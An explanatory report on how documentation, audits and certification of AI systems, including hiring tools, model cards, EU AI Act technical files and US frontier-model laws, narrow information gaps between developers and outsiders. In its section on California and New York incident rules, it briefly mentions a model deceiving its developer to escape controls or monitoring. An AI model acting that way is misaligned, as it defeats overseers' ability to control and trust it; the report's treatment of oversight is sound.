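# Auditing, certification and documentation of AI systems: how they work and whether they reduce information asymmetry

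## What audits, certificates and documentation are, and the problem they address

Documentation, auditing and certification are ways of giving outsiders reliable information about the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a company builds or uses. Documentation is the company's own written account of how a system works, what it is for and how it performed in tests. An auditor examines the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A certifying body formally declares that the system or organisation meets a standard. Accountants, food inspectors and product-safety regulators used these methods long before anyone applied them to AI. The organisations that develop AI systems know far more about them than the people who buy them, regulate them or live with their decisions, and these methods are meant to narrow that gap.

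### What the vendor of a hiring tool knows

An employer shopping for software that ranks job applicants sees a demonstration, a price and a contract. Behind these lies a good deal that only the vendor is placed to know. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), got a look at it between August 2023 and May 2024, when it audited a number of developers and providers of recruitment tools with their consent. The findings, in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), give an idea of what a buyer cannot see:

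- How accurate the tool is, and who decided that this was accurate enough. Vendors tended to set their own minimum targets. One had run no planned accuracy test before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random", though it did tell recruiters that the grades were only indicative.
- How the vendor checks for bias. Many applied the "four-fifths rule", under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the rate of the most successful group. But several vendors had never asked applicants for their gender or ethnicity, and guessed both, often from the name.
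- What the model learned from. Most vendors had reused candidates' information to train, test and maintain their tools, and several had used it to develop other products.
- How long the vendor keeps the data. One firm's privacy notice gave a limit of one year, but the clock restarted with every update to a profile, so the firm held most of its database indefinitely.

The employer could have asked the vendor about all this, and the ICO (2024) has since published questions for buyers to ask. In some of the audited cases, though, contracts were so vague that recruiters did not even know who was responsible for complying with the law. Even the regulator, which has legal powers that the employer lacks, learned these facts only by reading design documents and interviewing the vendors' staff.

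Applicants are worse placed than either, because a rejected applicant has no obvious way to find out alone whether software ranked the application. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. To belong to that group, they must show that they were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened". In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to dissolve the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company also points out that each customer switches on and configures the features for itself. A hearing on whether the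 suit can go ahead as a class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

### Information asymmetry and four kinds of attribute

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a dealing knows relevant facts that the other lacks. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, describes how this can arise at every step of the supply chain. Developers know more about a system than the organisations that deploy it, and those organisations know more than the regulator and the people affected. The asymmetry can also exist within one company, between the team that builds a system and the team that manages it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides the resulting difficulties into two problems.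 The selection problem is how the buyer can pick out a good supplier before the purchase, and the monitoring problem is how the buyer can tell afterwards whether the supplier is keeping to the agreement.

The severity of the information asymmetry depends on what the buyer wants to know. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge by inspection from those they can judge only by use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added "credence goods" in 1973, as *The Economics of Credence Goods* recounts. *The Quality of Audits* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2004), a study of food certification, used a further category, "Potemkin attributes". Cihon and colleagues applied the categories of credence goods and Potemkin attributes to AI.

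| Kind of attribute | Who can judge it, and when | Example in a hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The buyer, before purchase | Price, supported languages, fit with existing software |
| Experience | The buyer, through use | Speed, ease of use, how often recruiters overrule the ranking |
| Credence | Outsiders, but only over many observations or at great cost | Whether the tool disadvantages older applicants |
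| Potemkin | Insiders only | Whether the vendor tested the tool properly before launch |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for audits. Bias shows up only as a pattern over many decisions, so no single applicant or recruiter can see it, but an organised third party that collects enough decisions can. The thoroughness of testing before launch leaves no such trace in the product. Jahn and colleagues draw the same distinction in food, where a laboratory can find a contaminant in grain but no laboratory test can establish that an animal lived well. They argue that this changes how sellers behave. A seller who spends heavily on advertising a credence attribute risks losing that investment if a false claim is exposed, which gives buyers some reassurance. A false claim about a Potemkin attribute carries hardly any such risk, which contributes to the market failure that economists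 model as hidden quality. Jahn and colleagues propose inspection throughout the production process as the remedy.

For AI, the line between credence and Potemkin attributes can shift. Cihon and colleagues classify security as a credence attribute in one place and a Potemkin attribute in another. The classification depends largely on what information outsiders can get. If a vendor refuses to release any record of its tool's decisions, for example, only insiders can check the tool for bias.

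Developers may also lack the information themselves, a possibility that the word "asymmetry" obscures. The vendors who guessed ethnicity from names could generally not show that their guesses were good enough to detect bias, so they may have known no more about this than their customers. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that such ignorance can be convenient, because a company may be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew of or could have foreseen. Documentation duties and audits therefore have to make developers investigate what they would rather leave alone, as well as pass on what they already know.

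### Why disclosure is not yet accountability

Much of the writing on accountability for algorithms takes its definition from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, a public audit office typically exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. Scholars disagree over whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without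 it an actor is only supplying information, with no commitment to anything.

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor publishes a full and honest description of its model on its website. No particular body has to read it. A reader who notices that it doesn't mention age discrimination cannot make the vendor answer, and the vendor need not face consequences if the description reveals a problem. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, because it can give a forum information, but not as accountability itself. The ICO's audits come much closer to the definition because the vendors had to explain themselves to a particular body, which questioned their staff, made 296 recommendations and had legal powers it could use if needed.

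Yet neither the employers nor the applicants took part. Metcalf and colleagues think this is a flaw in the two-party model itself. They argue that when a regulator deals only with the companies it oversees, its standards drift towards what suits those companies. They want the public to be a third party, with access to the documentation and the right to challenge the regulator's judgement in court, as already happens with environmental impact assessments. Their examples are mainly from the United States, where courts look for an injury to an individual. A man wrongly arrested after a false face match can sue over the arrest, but he has no legal way to get the biased training data discarded. The case for a third party is weaker where regulators or representative bodies can already act for a whole group.

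### The terms

Documentation varies in detail. A model card is a short, structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Technical documentation is a fuller file on design, data, testing and risk controls that a developer keeps for regulators or auditors.

People use "audit" loosely, and the DRCF applies it to almost any assessment of an algorithm, from reading governance policies to inspecting code. It is more useful to define an audit as an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion, because the criteria determine what the conclusion means. The DRCF acknowledges that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance. The ICO measured its vendors against data protection law, so a vendor could have received a clean report even if its tool picked poor employees.

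*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, to undergo independent evaluation, and distinguishes it from transparency. A vendor can keep its model secret from the public and still be auditable, provided it keeps logs, can trace its data and gives the auditor access.

Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. Cihon and colleagues distinguish the certifier, who issues the statement, from the assessor, who examines whether the standard is met. For example, a government agency might certify a system based on a consulting firm's assessment. Sometimes the applicant certifies itself, which creates a conflict of interest.

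Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifying body is competent. In the food schemes that Jahn and colleagues examined, it was largely a formality and involved no supervision of the actual inspections. Even this was mostly missing in AI when the DRCF surveyed the field in 2022. Outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anybody could set up as an auditor of algorithms.

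A certificate mostly moves the information asymmetry rather than removing it. An employer who could not assess a hiring tool now has to assess the certifier. *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2003), a German study of food labels, points out that consumers can hardly judge the criteria behind a label or the quality of the inspection. This makes the label itself a Potemkin good, meaning one whose quality consumers cannot check for themselves.

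### Who audits, and when

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. This gives the auditor the best access and lets developers fix faults early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not find such audits credible and rarely see the results. A second-party audit is done by someone with ties to the audited organisation, such as a contractor or customer. In the food trade, this is typically a buyer inspecting a supplier's premises. Jahn and colleagues say that commercial buyers increasingly rely on certificates instead because such visits are expensive and tie them to particular suppliers.

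A third-party audit is done by an outsider independent of the auditee, whether a regulator, a specialist firm, an academic or a journalist. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy organisation, expects outsiders to bring fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than purely internal review. But its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. Independence does not solve that problem. An outside auditor may also not be fully independent, because one that is paid by the auditee and hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

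Assessments also differ in when they happen. An assessment before release can stop a faulty system from reaching anyone. In the EU's conformity assessment, for example, a product must be shown to meet legal requirements before sale. A reactive audit examines a system already in use, either routinely or because of a complaint or incident. Verma and colleagues warn that if an audit waits until then, harm can spread before the problem is fixed.

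The DRCF explains why an assessment before release cannot be enough. Testers cannot reproduce every condition of use, and some systems change their behaviour in response to the people and other algorithms around them. Developers may also retrain a model weekly or even daily, after which earlier test results may no longer hold. A reactive audit can examine what a system did in use, such as how a hiring tool treated actual applicants. It also fits Bovens's account better, because in that account an actor answers for conduct after the fact.

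### Record, check, report, consequence

Together, these practices form a four-step process. The developer records what it did, someone checks the record and the system, the checker reports to people who can use the result, and the report has consequences.

Without a record, an auditor can still study a system's outputs but cannot check most Potemkin attributes. The ICO, for example, could not establish how one vendor kept its training data separate from its test data, a basic precaution without which accuracy scores mean little. Such gaps are common in AI. Developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, according to Verma and colleagues. Metcalf and colleagues stress that even a tidy record has an inherent weakness, because the developer writes most of it and so chooses what goes in.

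Documentation that nobody checks rests only on the developer's word. The privacy notice that promised deletion after a year, for example, was wrong. Cihon and colleagues therefore advise assessors to gather their own evidence repeatedly, as well as reading what the applicant provides.

If the results of a check are not reported, only the auditee benefits. A published report can also leave out details that buyers need. The ICO published its general findings but sent the detailed results to each vendor separately. Its public case study calls the firm with the faulty privacy notice "Organisation A", so an employer cannot tell from it whether the firm is its own supplier. A certificate is a very short report, and Cihon and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. It may be false because the system does not meet the criteria. Or the system may meet criteria that do not serve their purpose,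 as would happen if a hiring tool passed the four-fifths rule using guessed ethnicities.

Finally, an audit has to have consequences. People the DRCF consulted said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress. The ICO's audits did better. Vendors accepted 97% of its recommendations in full and the rest in part, and the ICO later confirmed that the firms with the most serious outstanding problems had begun work on them. However, vendors may not carry out every recommendation they accept, and none of this gave rejected applicants a way to have their applications reconsidered.

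The first and last links also conflict. The more a company could lose from what its own files reveal, the less it will want to investigate or record. Heavier penalties for known harms could therefore leave auditors with less complete records, unless companies are also penalized for failing to test and keep records.

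## What developers must document, and who sees it

Researchers designed the best-known formats for documenting AI systems as voluntary aids to help people choose data and models. Lawmakers have since made some of this information compulsory and have also required much fuller records for regulators. Each format covers different facts, so an employer could read a complete model card for a hiring tool and still not know what data the vendor trained it on.

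### Datasheets for datasets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed something similar for the data that developers use to train and test AI models. The creators of a dataset answer questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: who created the dataset, why, and who paid for it.
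- Composition: what each record contains, whether the records are a sample of something larger, what errors or gaps they have, and which groups of people they cover.
- Collection: how the creators got the data, whom they paid to gather it, and whether the people in it knew and consented.
- Preprocessing: how the creators cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the raw version.
- Uses: which tasks the data suits and which it does not.
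- Distribution: who can have the data, and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who will correct and update it.

The wording of the questions discourages yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues also advise against automating the process, because they want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

The ICO found that some recruitment tools guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names. A datasheet would have exposed this, because the dataset's creators have to say in it whether they inferred any of the data and, if so, how they checked it. But a datasheet covers only the data, so a buyer can't learn from it how the finished model treats people. Its answers may also be wrong, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

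### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting a trained model on a card of one or two pages with nine sections. The first gives the model's developer, date, version and type, and the second lists its intended uses and the uses to avoid. The next two cover the factors that might affect performance, such as age, skin type or lighting, and the metrics and decision thresholds the developer chose. The other five cover the evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and remaining caveats.

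The results matter most, because the developer has to break them down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues use a failed 1976 lawsuit, which accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women, to explain why combinations matter. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black workers were men in its factories.

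One of the two sample cards describes a smile detector. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The other covers a tool that rates how "toxic" a comment is. The tool's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth performed more evenly. Because performance can change between versions, the card needs an update with every release.

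A model card can reveal a credence attribute such as bias but may leave the training data hidden. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that this data can be proprietary, as it was for the toxicity tool, and asked only for basic details in such cases. Readers also can't tell which unflattering tests the developer left out. The card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading cards, and they recommended using third-party audits alongside model cards.

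### System cards

Developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually publish a system card with a major release. This longer document covers both the model and its safeguards, and it often reports tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Outsiders can learn from a good system card that the developer found a risk before release and how it responded. But there is no agreed list of what a system card must include, so the developer chooses the tests and the level of detail. Outsiders cannot see the raw results or the findings that the developer considered too sensitive to publish.

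### Technical files and event logs

The EU's AI Act requires a much fuller record for "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents of this technical file under nine headings. The longest, on development, requires the developer to explain its main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs it made to comply. The developer must also describe the training data in datasheets and include test logs and test reports, signed and dated by the people responsible. Other headings cover human oversight, the choice of metrics, risk management, later changes and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

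Of all these formats, the technical file comes closest to exposing Potemkin attributes. An inspector can use it to check whether a vendor tested for age bias before launch, and a vendor that had not would need to forge a signed report to hide it. But the inspector cannot learn from the file about problems the developer never looked for, or what the tool did to a particular applicant.

Event logs fill the second of these gaps. The act's logging rule (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, monitor the system after sale and oversee its daily operation. Such a log could settle whether Workday's software scored a given applicant, which Workday disputes in the Mobley case.

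The rule sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The vendor of a hiring tool has to work out for itself which events are relevant. Even a detailed log may not show why an applicant scored badly. If it omits age or ethnicity, nobody can check the tool for bias on those grounds without getting the data elsewhere.

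### One test result in three documents

Suppose a vendor wants to know whether its hiring tool disadvantages older people. It runs 2,000 old applications through the tool and counts how many score at least 70, the minimum for the shortlist. Of the 1,500 applicants under 40, 450 (30%) reach that score, compared with 125 (25%) of the 500 aged 40 or over. The older group's rate is 83% of the younger group's, which passes the four-fifths rule.

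This takes one line in a model card. If the vendor follows Mitchell and colleagues and adds a confidence interval, the line also gives a range of about 70% to 99%. An employer who understands the range will see that the test was too small to show that the tool passes.

The technical file contains the signed test report, which shows an inspector that all the applications came from one supermarket chain and that the vendor guessed a third of the ages from graduation dates. It also shows that the vendor first set the shortlist mark at 75. At that mark, 20% of the younger applicants and 15% of the older ones got through. The older applicants' rate was 75% of the younger applicants' rate, so the tool failed and the vendor lowered the mark. This is important information for an employer that plans to raise the mark again.

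The test log has a row for every application, with the time, model version and score. The inspector counts 2,040 rows. The tool could not read 40 of the CVs, all from older applicants, and the vendor left them out of the calculation. In real use, applicants whose CVs the tool cannot read are not shortlisted. Including those 40 lowers the older group's rate to 23% and the ratio to 77%, which fails the rule.

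The model card's 83% figure was correct for the applications the vendor chose to count, but only someone with access to the log could discover that this choice determined the figure.

### The EU's duties and dates

Developers have to write the technical file before a high-risk system goes on sale, and keep it up to date. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the act to postpone it. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates, which also apply to logging, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the act does not yet require vendors of hiring tools to have a technical file.

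Some AI systems may never need technical documentation. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. It is not obvious whether routine retraining would count. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, can use a simplified form.

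General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four tasks for their developers:

- Keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
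- Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems.
- Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two tasks unless the model poses "systemic risk", the act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information developers must give business customers. It includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the origin of its data, but oddly no test results. Customers also have a general right to information that gives a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. It is hard to see how a developer could provide this without any test results, but customers may still have to argue for the results.

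Until European standards are ready, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code at the Commission's request. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk write a safety framework that sets out the severe risks they will look for and how they will reduce them. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared the chapter with American proposals and found that they all share the same core: a framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework, often with parts removed.

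The AI Office has had its full enforcement role since 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The July amendments also put it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff.

### California and New York

Two US state laws require disclosures from frontier developers, which the laws define as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws deal with catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so they do not apply to a typical vendor of hiring tools.

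| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
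| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Large developers must review their framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. These reports include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Large developers also include their risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part. In California, a developer can put all this in its system card.

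The definition of a critical safety incident excludes many events. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally count only events that do actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Under California's definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a copy of its frontier model if nobody was hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. In New York, even this deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

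### What each audience receives

| | The public | Customers | Regulators or auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk system (EU, from December 2027) | An entry in an EU database | Instructions for use | The technical file, and logs on request |
| General-purpose model (EU) | A summary of the training content | Information for building the model into a product | Technical documentation on request |
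| Frontier model (California and, from 2027, New York) | A safety framework and transparency reports, possibly with redactions | Nothing beyond what the public gets | Incident reports |

The public gets the least information about the systems most likely to affect an ordinary person's job or loan. A rejected job applicant can read a frontier model developer's safety framework, but has no right under these rules to see how often a hiring tool rejects people their age. Employers get more information, but the instructions for use they receive will not normally include the failed test or the 40 missing CVs.

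### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. A competitor with a vendor's technical file would learn its design choices, data sources and failed experiments without doing the work. Job applicants who knew exactly how a tool scored CVs could write theirs to suit it. A detailed account of where a frontier model's safeguards failed would help anyone trying to get past them. California therefore allows developers to make redactions in the documents they publish if these protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain the redactions where they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

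The usual reply is that a developer can show the full record to a checker who must keep it confidential. EU authorities can already see trade secrets and even source code, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out their duty to protect both. In the United States, a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would give licensed auditors unredacted material, though developers could impose reasonable security rules and limits on access, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Confidential access deals with most of the commercial objection, because regulators don't compete with developers. It deals less well with the security objection, because each extra person who sees the material could leak it. Letting inspectors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises would reduce that risk.

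If developers alone decide what is secret, they can label ordinary facts about their systems as proprietary, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that such claims can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) propose that developers should have to justify each claim to an independent authority, which would decide and record its reasons. They draw on a data protection case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that trade secrecy does not automatically override a person's right of access and that an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. They also doubt that training data gathered from public sources usually meets the legal test for a trade secret. A developer could reply that the way it selects and cleans such data is what its rivals would like to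 copy.

Confidential disclosure also does not help people who need the information themselves. Authors cannot enforce their copyright if only the AI Office knows which books a developer used, which is why the act requires a public summary of training content. Margoni and King think the Commission's template for this summary gives developers too much discretion. It relies on general description and rarely requires them to identify individual datasets, so an author may read the summary and still not know whether a developer used their book.

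Rejected applicants have a similar problem, although the EU's July amendments help somewhat. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work. Such a body could use a technical file to investigate a hiring tool on behalf of a group of applicants, without the file becoming public.

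All of this assumes that someone outside the company checks the documentation. Authorities see the documentation for general-purpose models only if they ask for it. The vendor of a hiring tool will normally carry out the EU conformity assessment itself, so its technical file may go unread outside the company unless a regulator has the staff and a reason to request it.

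## How audit and certification schemes are built

The designers of an audit scheme have to decide what the auditor examines, against which criteria and with what access. They also decide who may act as auditor, who chooses the auditor and who pays. Other decisions cover what the public can read, how long the result stays valid and what happens to a company that fails. Two schemes that both promise an "independent audit" can differ on nearly all of these points.

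### The design choices

An auditor can examine a model, a product built on it, or the whole organisation. Looking at only one of these can produce a finding that is correct but misleading. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways this can happen at a company that builds frontier models:

- The auditor tests the public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company.
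- The company relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so customers no longer use the system that the auditor saw.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination is not.
- The company protects its public service well and its stored model files badly. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hiring tools raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If each customer configures the tool for itself, as Workday's customers reportedly do, a test of the default settings may reveal little about how one employer's version treated applicants.

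Audit criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) call for criteria specific enough for an auditor to decide from the evidence whether the auditee meets each one. "The vendor must disclose the selection rate for each ethnic group" would qualify, unlike "the tool must be fair".

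Criteria can also test for compliance or for adequacy. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks that a company follows its own safety policy. In an adequacy audit, the auditor also judges whether the policy is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares the difference to marking an essay, where a teacher can see at a glance that the student answered the question but has to work to judge the argument. Compliance audits are cheaper, but a company with an undemanding policy can pass one easily.

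Auditors' access ranges from sending a system questions to interviewing staff and inspecting the model's internals. A scheme also needs a rule for when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors already do. They also want test environments that the company cannot monitor, because it could otherwise prepare its systems to pass the tests.

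The auditor must be competent and independent. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if it takes a fee for the audit under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Most schemes rely on safeguards because the auditee usually picks and pays the auditor. Typical safeguards are a ban on fees that depend on the result, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff can move between auditor and auditee.

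Lam and colleagues would require the published report to state at least whether the auditee met each criterion, the overall result and the auditor's opinion. But Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes, so the report may describe only the system after those fixes.

Audit results go out of date as a system changes, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor settings that change quickly. Each finding would come with a list of the assumptions behind it and would expire once an important one no longer held.

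A company that fails an audit may get a list of problems to fix, lose its certificate, pay a fine or have to withdraw its product. Under a voluntary scheme, it may face no penalty.

### The steps of one audit

Lam and colleagues work with BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, and they modelled their "criterion audit" on financial auditing. They worked it out in detail for a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring tools. It has five steps:

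1. The auditor learns how the tool works and whether the vendor has tested it for bias, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The vendor submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more where necessary and forms a provisional opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching the vendor repeat a calculation.
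4. The auditor publishes a report in a standard format. The vendor may see it beforehand, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions.
5. The tool receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

Eight of the 14 criteria concern the statistics. They require the vendor to define the tool, describe the dataset, explain what counts as a positive outcome, and disclose how each group's selection rate compares with that of the most favoured group. Three require a named person or team to be responsible for bias and to have done that job. The last three require a risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't judge whether they are reliable without knowing how the vendor produced them. For example, if a risk assessment showed that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the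 auditor would need to ask whether the vendor's selection rate takes page position into account.

The earlier example of the vendor that tested its tool on 2,000 old applications shows what such an audit can find. The New York law covers sex and race or ethnicity, so an auditor who kept to it would not ask about age. If the same criteria covered age, the vendor would have to describe its dataset, and the auditor would learn that every application came from one supermarket chain. The vendor would also have to justify its shortlist mark of 70, which might reveal the failed test at 75. The 40 unreadable CVs are harder to find. If the auditor only watched the vendor repeat its calculation on the same 2,000 rows, the result would again be 83%. The auditor would have to ask for the original log to discover the missing applicants.

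This weakness comes from a deliberate choice by Lam and colleagues. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In what they call indirect verification, the vendor runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that this is more efficient and that auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work, but they concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. A mixed approach, in which the auditor repeats a few important tests on data that the vendor did not select, would avoid much of the problem with less work than testing everything.

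### Five schemes compared

The table compares five real or proposed schemes. In the EU column, a "notified body" is an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products under EU law.

| | EU conformity assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act verifiers | White House pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Due from December 2027 for hiring tools | In use | Audits from 2028 | Bill in Congress | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
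| What the auditor examines | One high-risk system and the developer's quality management | How a company manages AI, within a chosen scope | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Protection against catastrophic risk across the company | The company's safety controls |
| Criteria | The AI Act | The ISO standard | The law and the developer's own framework | "Acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk | Not yet set |
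| Access | The file, then more if a notified body needs it | Documents, records and interviews | Necessary materials, unredacted | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Not specified |
| Who checks | The developer or a notified body | A private certification body | A competent third party | A federally licensed organisation | An external auditor |
| Who picks the checker | The developer, in most cases | The company | The developer | The developer | The company |
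| What the public sees | A database entry | Usually the certificate | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report | Not specified |
| How long it holds | Until a substantial change; certificates last four or five years at most | Three years, with yearly visits | One year | Six months at most | Not specified |
| After a failure | No sale, repairs or fines | No certificate | Recommendations; fines for breaking the law | Repairs, fines or an emergency order | No legal penalty |

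### The EU: self-checks and notified bodies

Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will carry out the EU's conformity assessment themselves. The developer confirms that its quality management meets the AI Act's requirements, checks the technical file against them, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a first-party audit, so the mark on a hiring tool is the vendor's own statement that the tool complies, though the vendor can be fined if that statement is false.

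Developers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose the self-check only if they have applied European standards or specifications that the Commission recognises. Otherwise they need a notified body. For AI in products such as medical devices, existing product laws determine whether a notified body takes part.

A notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical file. If the body is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself. It can ask to examine the model only after other reasonable methods have failed. Hiring tools get a much less demanding check, so two CE marks can represent different amounts of scrutiny.

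### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying a process

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, certified companies include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM.

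Private certification bodies carry out the inspections, not the standards organisations. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these bodies since 2025, and national accreditation services check them. In January 2026 the UK's service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first body it accredited under its scheme.

The certificate applies to how a company manages AI, not to how any system behaves. As CEPA points out, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. The hiring-tool vendor could hold one if it had a procedure for bias tests, a person in charge of them and a signed record of its decision to lower the shortlist mark. The tool could still disadvantage older applicants. The certificate may not cover the hiring tool at all, because a company can certify only parts of its AI operations, as some large companies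 have done.

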